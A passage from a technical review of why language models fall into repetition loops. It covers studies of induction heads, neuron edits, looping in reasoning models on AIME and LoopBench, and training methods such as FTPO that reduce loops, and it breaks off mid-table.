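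The effect on loops was also less specific to induction heads than it appears from the table. Disabling random heads reduced loops somewhat, and disabling more than the top 3% of induction heads made repetition increase again. Many heads evidently contribute to a loop, and too much damage to the network can itself cause repetition.

### When induction heads dominate the output

A token's final score combines contributions from many heads and neurons. Wang and Yin (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that induction heads come to dominate this total during repetition, leaving other heads with almost no influence. They call this dominance "toxicity".

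A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the induction heads add 8 to the score of a repeated word, while the rest of the network adds 3 to the score of a new word. The repeated word's lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable as the new one. Halving the heads' contribution to 4 would cut the lead to 1 and the ratio to 2.7. The heads could still copy a name when the rest of the network scored the name and an alternative equally, because a lead of 4 makes the name about 55 times as probable.

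Wang and Yin propose limiting the dominance of these heads without removing them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* calls this approach induction head descaling. It seems more promising than disabling the heads, because Doan and colleagues found that disabling them damages pattern recognition.

### Features that increase repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If *x* is the activity at one position, the approximation is

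$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature *i*, $d_i$ is its direction and *b* is a constant. Adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the model's activity strengthens the feature.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method on three models in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They first found the layers that contributed most to continuing prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack", then strengthened each feature in those layers and had the model answer questions. They called a feature a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

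Strengthening these features therefore increases repetition by definition. Switching them off is the more informative test. The scores below are for questions that ask for lists:

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Random features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
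| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Switching off the features cut the repetition score by a quarter to a half on these questions. On simple factual questions, where the models already repeated less, it lowered the score by at most 0.03. The score also counts ordinary reuse of words, so a lower score doesn't always mean fewer loops. In a separate comparison on list questions, switching off the features gave 0.13 in all three models, while nucleus sampling gave 0.14 to 0.19.

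The features that Yao and colleagues found with more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics, so they may not be specific to repetition. Strengthening a feature for names could fill an answer with names, and the same few might then recur. Some of these features may represent content that often repeats in lists, while other parts of the network do the copying.

### Editing one neuron

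If a few neurons sustain a loop, a permanent change to them might prevent it. Lazaridis and colleagues tried this on four Gemma 4 models, which often looped when listing constellations, television episodes and other facts. They ranked neurons by how much each one supported the next token of a loop, *t*:

$$\Delta_n=-\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(t\mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

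Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position *p*. The score estimates how much the log probability of the loop's token would change if that activation were set to zero, so a negative score means the neuron supports the loop.

In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops that had occurred in 128 attempts. But Lazaridis and colleagues had used those same prompts and random seeds to choose the edit. On 96 new attempts, the edit only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, removing 5 and causing 3 new ones.

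| Model | Edit | Loops in the 128 attempts used to choose it | Loops in 96 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | Two neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Three experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts, so the researchers disabled experts instead of neurons. This did no better than disabling experts at random. The E4B edit has the best support because it beat all five random edits of the same size, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

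The edits may not work as well on other tasks. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the original ones, and every loop in the new attempts came from those four. The two-neuron edit also reduced the average share of required list items in E2B's answers from 80% to 70%.

Lazaridis and colleagues didn't find a stable loop circuit either. When they ranked the neurons again using other looping outputs, the rankings barely matched, even for the same prompt. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the loop's next token, but the edit that worked best on the original prompts was in layer 10. When they zeroed the three neurons in that layer that most supported the loops, four of the 13 loops remained, so other neurons could keep a loop going without them.

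A similar edit to 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced looping outputs from 181 to 104 out of 400. It stopped 111 outputs from looping and caused 34 others to loop. Of the 111, 54 still ran to the length limit.

When Lazaridis and colleagues raised the limit to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the two smaller Gemma models kept most of their improvement. The 26B and 31B models often moved from exact repetition to endless self-correction. The 31B model generated thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, writing "The Detail...no...I am looping" and starting again. Disabling more experts in the 26B model removed the exact loops late in its answers but caused failures on prompts that had worked before.

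### Loops without a dedicated circuit

Mahaut and Franzon challenge the assumption, found in accounts based on induction heads, that a loop is ordinary copying that has gone too far. They compare two kinds of repetition in the same model. Pythia models wrote the same repeated passages either after ordinary text or after a prompt that already contained two copies. If one circuit caused both kinds, the same heads should be responsible.

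A mapping trained for each head in Pythia-1.4B converted the head's output to scores for the vocabulary. The head's support for the next token of the loop was then compared with its support for the most probable token that would break the loop. A positive difference means that the head favors the loop.

When the prompt contained copies, a few heads strongly promoted the loop, most had almost no effect, and some suppressed it. In loops that began after ordinary text, most heads promoted the loop a little and none clearly suppressed it. One head in layer 10 promoted repetition only when the prompt contained copies. A head in layer 8 promoted loops after ordinary text but suppressed repetition of the supplied copies.

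Two other heads, in layers 4 and 9, contributed in both cases. After ordinary text, they became fully active only in the second cycle of the loop, when the context had enough repetition to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions then trigger the copying.

The two kinds of repetition also develop at different times. In a November 2025 revision of their paper, Mahaut and Franzon report that copying relies on dedicated heads that specialize gradually over training. They also report that loops after ordinary text appear earlier and have no clearly defined circuit. If these loops appear before the copying heads have specialized, those heads can't be necessary for them.

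Their head measurements capture only what each head's output favors directly, not its influence through later layers, and the researchers didn't disable heads to see which loops stopped. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated in both cases, so the separation may depend on model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed a pattern similar to Pythia-1.4B's, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

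Other results still fit the idea that many parts of the network contribute to repetition. Doan and colleagues reduced loops by disabling random heads, and most loops persisted when Hiraoka and Inui disabled the repetition neurons. A loop can probably begin without a dedicated copying circuit and later rely on one as the copies accumulate.

### Models that can't keep repeating

Models can also fail in the opposite way. When asked to repeat a single word, they often switch to unrelated text after many copies. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* and treat it as a security weakness because an ordinary user can trigger it.

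Yona and colleagues trace the failure to attention sinks. In many models, the first token of a text receives a very large share of attention regardless of its content, and fluent output depends on this pattern. They identified the circuit that produces the pattern and showed that a long run of repeated tokens disrupts it.

One possible explanation is that attention takes a weighted average, and an average of identical values equals that value, whatever the weights. In a long run of one word, the average from a head in the first layer therefore becomes almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of the text. Later layers could then process the repeated words as if they were the first token.

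Repetition therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to continue the pattern. The slight dips that Chen and Wang saw in three models after many copies may be related, though nobody has shown that attention sinks caused them.

### How much a circuit can explain

The evidence on circuits explains how models carry out loops better than it explains why loops occur. Hiraoka and Inui intervened once a loop had started, as did Doan and colleagues, so their results concern what keeps a loop going. Lazaridis and colleagues changed the model from the start of each answer, but their edits worked best on the prompts used to choose them.

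Loops don't require induction heads. A Markov model has no attention, yet greedy decoding from one must eventually loop if it never stops. Having induction heads isn't enough to cause frequent loops either. The same GPT-2 Large network looped often under greedy decoding but hardly ever under unmodified sampling.

The circuits help explain how a model could copy a nonsense sentence it never saw in training, and why removing its ability to copy also makes it worse at using examples. They also connect the training data to the loops. If copying improves a network's predictions during training, the network develops heads that copy, and those heads remain active when the model processes its own output.

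Comparing long, free-running outputs from HAPAX and an ordinary model of the same size would test how much the copying circuit matters. If HAPAX entered loops just as often but left them sooner, the circuit would mainly sustain loops. If it rarely entered them, the circuit would have a larger role in starting them.

A complete account of the copying circuit still wouldn't explain every cause of repetition. The larger Gemma models seemed to get stuck because they couldn't recall a fact, and their output continued to include attempts to recall it after the edits had removed most of the exact repetition.

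## Loops in reasoning models and training against them

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought thousands of tokens long before it answers, and along the way it may reach a step it can't complete. These models often loop much more than ordinary chat models. In the Phi-4 family, for example, Pipis and colleagues found that the version tuned only to follow instructions looped very little on competition mathematics, while the reasoning versions looped in more than 40% of responses.

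Reasoning models may loop partly because of the text they learn from. A worked chain of thought restates facts, rechecks steps and starts over after a dead end. These moves are useful in moderation, but each takes the model back to something it has already written.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. At temperature 0, all nine looped:

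| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The OpenThinker3 rows are the most informative because both models learned by distillation from QwQ-32B, which looped in 4% of responses. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop at the same rate. The 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30%, so most of its loops must come from failures to learn what the teacher does, which Pipis and colleagues call errors in learning.

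Models also looped more on harder problems, except for the Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy ones. For the same small student, the rate was 51% on the 20 hardest problems and 13% on the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," so difficulty with the mathematics is evidently not the only cause of loops.

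*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured a looser kind of loop, in which a model returns to an approach it has already rejected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did this in 83% of its failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems under greedy decoding and 48% with nucleus sampling. For the 7B model, the figures were 52% and 38%. Verbatim loops mostly disappeared at higher temperatures in Pipis and colleagues' tests, so sampling seems to reduce verbatim repetition more than it reduces returns to rejected approaches.

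### Hedging on a hard step

Errors in learning could produce any kind of bad text. Pipis and colleagues explain why they would produce loops in particular.

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. The correct step is one of five candidates, depending on the problem, and the student can't work out which. If it gives the restart a probability of $q_0$ and the candidates $q_1$ to $q_5$, its average loss is

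$$-0.3\log q_0-\frac{0.7}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log q_i$$

This is lowest at $q_0=0.3$ and $q_i=0.14$. The student has to divide 0.7 among all five candidates, while the restart is easy to recognize and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restarts, even though the student assigns 0.7 in total to moving forward. When it gets back to the same point, the probabilities are the same, so it restarts again.

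If the restart has probability *p* and the model can't tell the *n* candidates apart, each candidate gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, the restart becomes the most likely option once there are three candidates, since each gets only about 0.23. Pipis and colleagues call the result risk aversion, but it is the best prediction the model can make and requires no preference for safety.

The argument treats each step as a single choice, but a model chooses one token at a time. If all five candidates began with "So", that token would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would at least begin a new step. Hedging produces a loop most easily when the candidates begin with different tokens.

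### The star-graph task

Nobody can list the possible next steps and their true probabilities in a real reasoning model. Pipis and colleagues therefore adapted a path-finding puzzle that Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan published in 2024. The puzzle is a star-shaped network with several arms leading out from a central root. The model reads a shuffled list of connections between randomly numbered nodes and has to write the path from the root to the tip of one arm.

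Every node beyond the root has only one exit, so the later moves are easy. At the root, the model must work out which arm leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained to predict the next node learned the easy moves early and then guessed which arm to take at the root.

Pipis and colleagues placed a start node before the root and replaced the direct path with a walk that imitates a chain of thought. At each node, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

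They trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such walks. With five arms of four steps each, greedy decoding often alternated between the start and the root until it ran out of tokens. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking an arm at random would have succeeded in 20%. With arms of two steps, the model learned to choose the right arm and didn't loop. The probability of returning to the start was the same in both cases, so the difference in looping came from the difficulty of the choice.

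### Why a higher temperature helps only partly

In another version, the training walks sometimes explore a wrong arm. The table compares their probabilities at the root with those of a student that can't tell the arms apart:

| Move from the root | Training walks | Student that can't tell the arms apart |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the start | 30% | 30% |
| Correct arm | 50% | 14% |
| Each of the four wrong arms | 5% | 14% |

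At temperature 0, the student always returns to the start. At temperature 1, it enters an arm 70% of the time, which breaks the loop, but it picks the correct arm on only 14% of its visits to the root. On average, it needs about 3.6 times as many visits as the training walks to pick the correct arm.

The trained model behaved much like this student. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 67.4 nodes, about 2.7 times a perfect learner's 24.6. The ratio would probably have been higher without the length limit. The model reached the goal in 72% of tests, whereas a perfect learner with the same limit would almost always have succeeded.

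The OpenThinker3 models showed a similar pattern on AIME problems. Raising the temperature removed most of their loops, but their responses remained substantially longer than their teacher's. A higher temperature makes the model try alternatives to restarting more often, but doesn't make it better at choosing the right one.

### Errors that persist across visits

Loops also appeared in a version of the task with nothing hard to learn. The training walks choose an arm at random, follow it to the tip and return to the start if it was the wrong one, so a model only has to learn to give each of the five arms a probability of 20%.

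The trained model came close, with errors of about five percentage points, but it tended to favor the same arms each time it returned to the root. Under greedy decoding, its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. It entered its most visited arm almost 12 times on average and found the goal in 44% of tests. Its accuracy rose to about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. Its walks at temperature 1 were as long as the training walks because the errors were small.

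Some of the persistence must come from the probabilities the model learned. Self-reinforcement could explain why the top choice persisted, since the model had just written it. But the second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never writes it.

These loops are weaker evidence of errors in learning than loops caused by hedging. Even a perfect model would give all five arms equal probability, so under greedy decoding it would loop too if the software always broke ties in favor of the same arm. The training walks had no memory of which arms they had tried, and greedy decoding removes the randomness that made up for this lack of memory.

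Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks by lowering the probability of each arm already visited by ten percentage points and sharing the difference among the unvisited arms. The model trained on these walks never entered the same arm twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

The two causes can also combine. In a star with ten arms, the training walks took the correct arm half the time and otherwise chose among four of the wrong ones, at 12.5% each. If the student has tried one wrong arm and can recognize it but can't distinguish the other nine, its best estimate is 12.5% for that arm and 9.7% for each of the others (the remaining 87.5% divided by nine). Greedy decoding therefore returns to the one arm the student can identify as wrong. In this test, the trained model visited its most-visited arm about 17 times on average and reached the goal in 15% of cases.

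### How a few looping examples lock the model in

In these experiments, the probability of returning to the start didn't rise as a loop continued, unlike in real language models. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the rise by making 0.1% of the training walks alternate endlessly between the start and the root, after which the probability climbed toward 1 during a loop. Without those walks, it stayed near 0.3 in the version with exploration and generally fell in the version without exploration.

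An accurate predictor would do the same. In an ordinary walk, going from the start to the root and straight back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Five such trips in a row happen about once in 2,400 walks, but one walk in 1,000 loops forever, so after five trips the walk is more likely to be a looping one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of another return from the root is 30% on the first visit, 39% after three trips, 84% after five and more than 99% after eight.

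The examples were too rare to noticeably affect the start of a walk, but they made loops much worse. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns from the root rose from about 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. When the model had no hard choice to make, Pipis and colleagues needed 1% looping walks to produce a similar rise in confidence, and the effect on accuracy was small.

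Web text contains some passages that repeat many times, so a language model could learn the same behavior in pretraining. A small amount of such text was enough to produce the behavior in this task, but the experiment does not show that such text is its source in real models.

Pipis and colleagues later retrained the small models because a reader found that padding tokens, which only fill out short examples, had affected the original training. Some effects were weaker in the corrected results, but the main conclusions stayed the same.

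### Tests on real chains of thought

To look for hedging in a real model, Pipis and colleagues took two AIME solutions in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had looped. They cut each one off at a point where the model got stuck, then had the model and its teacher continue from there. GPT-5 judged whether each of 50 continuations sampled at temperature 0.7 made progress.

| Where the student got stuck | Student continuations that progressed | Teacher continuations that progressed | Teacher under greedy decoding |
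|---|---|---|---|
| Restating how to sort a pair of letters | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | No loops |
| Returning to the same contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | No loops |
| Rechecking three sums it had already found | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Looped every time |

The first two rows fit the theory well. Given the same text, the teacher assigned much more probability to moving forward than the student did. In the contradiction example, the student had left one digit of a number out of a sum, noticed that the result was impossible, started over and made the same mistake.

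In the last row, the text already contained several rounds of the student's confused reasoning, and the teacher couldn't escape the loop under greedy decoding either. Poor context can evidently trap a model that had no trouble earlier in the same solution, which could also limit on-policy distillation. Because the two problems were chosen for study, they can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how many real loops it explains.

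### Circular reasoning and LoopBench

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test set of 700 problems from seven types of task that tend to cause loops. Three types are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are logical tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and paradoxes. The researchers counted repeated digits ("numerical loops") separately from repeated sentences ("statement loops").

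| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
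| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Duan and colleagues tested the models in the last four rows through their providers' online services. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading closed models of 2025, looped far less than the open models and almost never by repeating sentences. Neither looped on AIME 2025. These rates describe the whole service rather than the model alone, since a provider can also choose the decoding settings or cut off a loop in its own software.

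Numerical loops appeared in models of every kind, while statement loops were common only in reasoning models. Some repetition in a long calculation is correct, because decimals such as 1/7 = 0.142857142857… repeat. Duan and colleagues limited the required precision to 500 digits to distinguish a long answer from an endless one.

They report no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the table suggests how both results could hold. Within each family, statement loops become less common as the models get larger. In the Qwen3 models, numerical loops become more common with size, and the total hardly changes. AIME solutions contain few calculations hundreds of digits long, so a test on AIME would mostly pick up the decline in statement loops.

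Distillation alone doesn't determine how often a model loops either. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another distilled model, looped in 15.4% of LoopBench responses, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B. How much a student model fails to learn probably affects the rate more than whether it was distilled.

### Repeated ideas before repeated words

Duan and colleagues also examined the text just before statement loops. They recorded the model's internal state for each sentence and sorted the states into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar meanings would tend to share a group. Before the exact repetition began, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words. Sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" became unusually frequent around this time.

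This makes it possible to predict some loops. A classifier gives each sentence *i* a score $x_i$, which is higher when the model's state resembles a loop. The detector adds up the scores that exceed a reference value *r*:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

It raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. One odd sentence has little effect on the sum, but a steady drift toward looping keeps raising it.

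Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they started, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious limitation where loops are rare. If 5% of responses loop and the detector catches 74% of them with a false alarm rate of 28%, only about one alarm in eight is correct. The alarm would therefore need to trigger something harmless that takes little compute, such as briefly raising the temperature.

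### Loops in Gemini

Loops also occur in widely used products, including Google's Gemini models. In August 2025, as PC Gamer reported, a user posted a conversation in which Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug. Its output called it a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. As in the pattern Duan and colleagues describe, one idea recurred in varied words before the exact repetition began.

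Loops remained a concern in the next generation. Google's November 2025 *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Developers had often lowered the temperature to make answers more consistent, and the guide advises them to remove that setting from existing code.

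A user on Google's developer forum described a loop in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*. Given a problem about manipulating binary numbers, the model tested its solution on 67,108,863, then on 67,108,864, and so on until it reached the token limit without giving an answer. The user estimated that this affected 3% to 5% of responses involving logic or code. Because the number changes each time, a detector that looks only for long exact repeats could miss this kind of loop.

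Developers can no longer adjust these settings in some later models. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and returns an error if a developer sets a frequency or presence penalty. Developers therefore have to rely on Google to prevent loops.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Penalties during decoding are a poor remedy for loops in reasoning models, since one such penalty, DRY, lowered accuracy by up to 14.2 points in Chen and Wang's tests. Several developers have instead trained models to avoid loops.

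Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 article about a reasoning model small enough to run on a phone, gives the share of looping responses after each stage of training:

| Training stage | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which includes worked chains of thought | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on more worked chains of thought | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
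| Reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty | 0.36% |

Supervised fine-tuning is likelihood training on example answers. It barely changed the loop rate, probably because good examples don't show the model what to do when it is about to loop.

Preference training uses the model's own loops. For each prompt, Liquid AI generated five answers by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and another language model scored them. Liquid AI labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If any of the six looped, it used a looping answer as the rejected one instead, regardless of score. Training then made the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

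The last stage of training rewarded answers that passed automatic checks and, early on, penalized repeated n-grams. The loop rate fell by more than 90%. The figures don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rewards, which also discourage loops because a looping response never reaches an answer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and Pipis and colleagues found loop rates of 45% and 43% for the two models on AIME problems. On LoopBench the totals were similar, at 41.9% and 41.2%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning usually samples training answers at a fairly high temperature, where loops are rare, so there are few to penalize. Pipis and colleagues add that this kind of training resembles distillation from the model's own best attempts. If the model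 still can't learn the hard step from those attempts, it will keep hedging.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

Ordinary preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), compares whole answers, although a looping answer may be good until the loop begins. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) changes the model's preference at only one position. *Antislop* (2026) introduced FTPO to reduce overused phrases. FTPO cut them by 90% without harming test scores, while DPO removed fewer and made the writing worse.

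Liquid AI adapted FTPO to loops in July 2026, in a procedure it calls Antidoom:

1. Generate answers to difficult prompts at a low temperature, which makes loops more likely.
2. Find answers in which a section of text repeats at least four times.
3. Go to the point where the model begins to repeat the section for the first time. The first token of that repeat is the rejected token.
4. Take up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at the same position. These are the chosen tokens.
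5. Reduce the number of examples with very common rejected tokens, so that a few words don't dominate the training.
6. Train the model to prefer the chosen tokens at that position, and stop early.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common rejected tokens were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". The word "the" accounted for 11% of cases. These words are often useful. The fifth step matters because Liquid AI found that suppressing them too strongly made reasoning worse.

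The training loss has two parts. Let $z_r$ be the model's raw score for the rejected token, $z_c$ its score for a chosen token and $\Delta_c=z_c-z_r$ the lead of the chosen one. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives the first part as an average over the chosen tokens *C*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\log\bigl(1+e^{\,\varepsilon-\Delta_c}\bigr),\qquad w_c=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{\varepsilon-\Delta_c}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)$$

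Suppose ε = 2, the rejected token "Wait" has a score of 5, and the chosen token "So" has a score of 4. The lead is −1, so "So" contributes a loss of 3.05. If training raises the lead to 1, the weight $w_c$ falls to 0.5 and the loss to 0.66. At a lead of 2, "So" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Wait" and the loss is zero, so training stops pushing "Wait" down.

The second part of the loss penalizes changes from the original model in the scores of all other tokens. The scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can change by up to 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty is much weaker than for the other tokens.

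Training stops when, on average, about 35% of the chosen tokens have become more probable than the rejected one. Under greedy decoding, only one needs to do so to change what the model writes.

### Results and side effects

Liquid AI reports that the share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Scores on other tests rose too. Because the training examples contained no new mathematics or programming, Liquid AI attributes the gains to answers the model could already produce once it stopped looping.

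Training for too long with this method often created new loops, and even a successful round could expose other tokens that started loops. Liquid AI sometimes ran a second round to remove those loops.

Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored higher as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After it, both models scored best near temperature 0 and worse as the temperature approached 1. Liquid AI concludes that the common advice to run reasoning models at a high temperature may have more to do with avoiding loops than with exploring different solutions. The star-graph results are consistent with this for a model that has learned its task well, since a perfect learner would do best with greedy decoding when the training walks favor the correct move. But results from two small models aren't enough to establish this for reasoning models in general.

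### FTPO in Jais 3

*Jais 3*, published in November 2026, tests FTPO on a much wider range of model sizes. The Jais team started from the existing K2 Horizon model family and continued likelihood training on data with a large share of Arabic text, then applied supervised fine-tuning, FTPO and reinforcement learning. For FTPO, each model generated its own loops, which gave 10,500 to 11,500 training examples per model.

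The team then measured loops on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 22,000 tokens per answer:

| Parameters | Before supervised fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
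| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning increased looping in all six models, and FTPO then reduced it below 2% in each. The largest model looped least before FTPO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FTPO also raised the average score on Arabic tests by about two points.

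FTPO also reversed the relation between temperature and looping. Before FTPO, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of answers at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterward, the rate was between 1.1% and 1.9% at all three temperatures and rose slightly with temperature. Low temperatures had increased looping mainly by making the model reliably pick the tokens that started loops.

The benefit of FTPO may not last through further training. The smaller K2 Horizon models went through a short FTPO stage before the Jais team began work on them, yet their Jais 3 versions looped in 9% to 17% of answers by the end of continued likelihood training. If the original models rarely looped, that training undid most of FTPO's benefit.

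Reinforcement learning reduced loops a little more. For prompts that tested instruction following, the reward penalized repeated words, n-grams and sentences unless the prompt had asked for the repetition. An answer with degenerate repetition could receive at most −0.5, even if it met every instruction. On mathematics and programming problems, an answer that hit the length limit received no reward.

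These loop rates probably overstate how well FTPO works, because the team used the same detector to find training examples and measure the results. The detector looks for repeated sections of up to 1,024 characters, so it misses longer cycles and ideas repeated in different words. Those failures can replace exact loops, as they did in the larger models that Lazaridis and colleagues edited. The higher test scores after FTPO are reassuring, since a model that merely rephrased itself until it reached the limit would not have scored higher.

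FTPO also differs from unlikelihood training, which penalizes repeated tokens throughout the text, because it intervenes only where a loop starts. But it doesn't teach the model the step it was missing, because the chosen tokens are only plausible alternatives and nobody checks whether they lead to a correct answer. In the star-graph task, the equivalent would be to lower the probability of returning to the start until it fell below 14%. The model would then guess an arm instead of looping, and would reach the goal in about 20% of tests, up from 5%.

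To address the missing step, Pipis and colleagues propose changing the training examples. A developer could find the points in a teacher's solutions that the student predicts worst and add short hints there, so that the student is less likely to hedge. Pipis and colleagues have left testing this on real reasoning models to future work.

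## Does repetition show a gap between objective and intention?

Likelihood training gives a language model one task, predicting text. People usually want something else from it, such as a useful answer or a readable story. Some researchers take loops as evidence that this difference matters. Their argument has three steps:

1. Models trained by likelihood produce loops that nobody wants.
2. The training objective causes the loops, rather than imperfect learning, the data or the decoding rule.
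3. So predicting text and writing what people want are different goals.

Few people would dispute the first step, though it applies most clearly to models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which were trained only to maximize likelihood. Most models in current products have also had preference training or reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute their loops to likelihood training alone.

The second step is ambiguous. It could mean that a model with the lowest possible loss would still loop. This is false if people sample from the model's unmodified probabilities, because such a model would match the distribution of human text exactly, and people hardly ever write loops. The second step could also mean that the loss penalizes loops too weakly to remove them. The evidence for this is much better, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that the right distribution minimizes the loss but the loss penalizes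 departures from it too weakly.

The third step could be true even if the second is false. Web pages contain spam, false claims and unanswered questions, and a model that imitated the web perfectly would produce all of these. This is enough to show that predicting web pages differs from helping a reader, even without evidence from loops. It is uncertain how much loops add to the case.

### Four places where a gap can open

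A model's output can depart from what people want at several points between the choice of training text and the finished answer. The findings so far fall at different points:

| Where the gap opens | Findings that belong there |
|---|---|
| Between what people want and what human text contains | Worked solutions restate facts and start over, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on more repetitive text write more repetitively |
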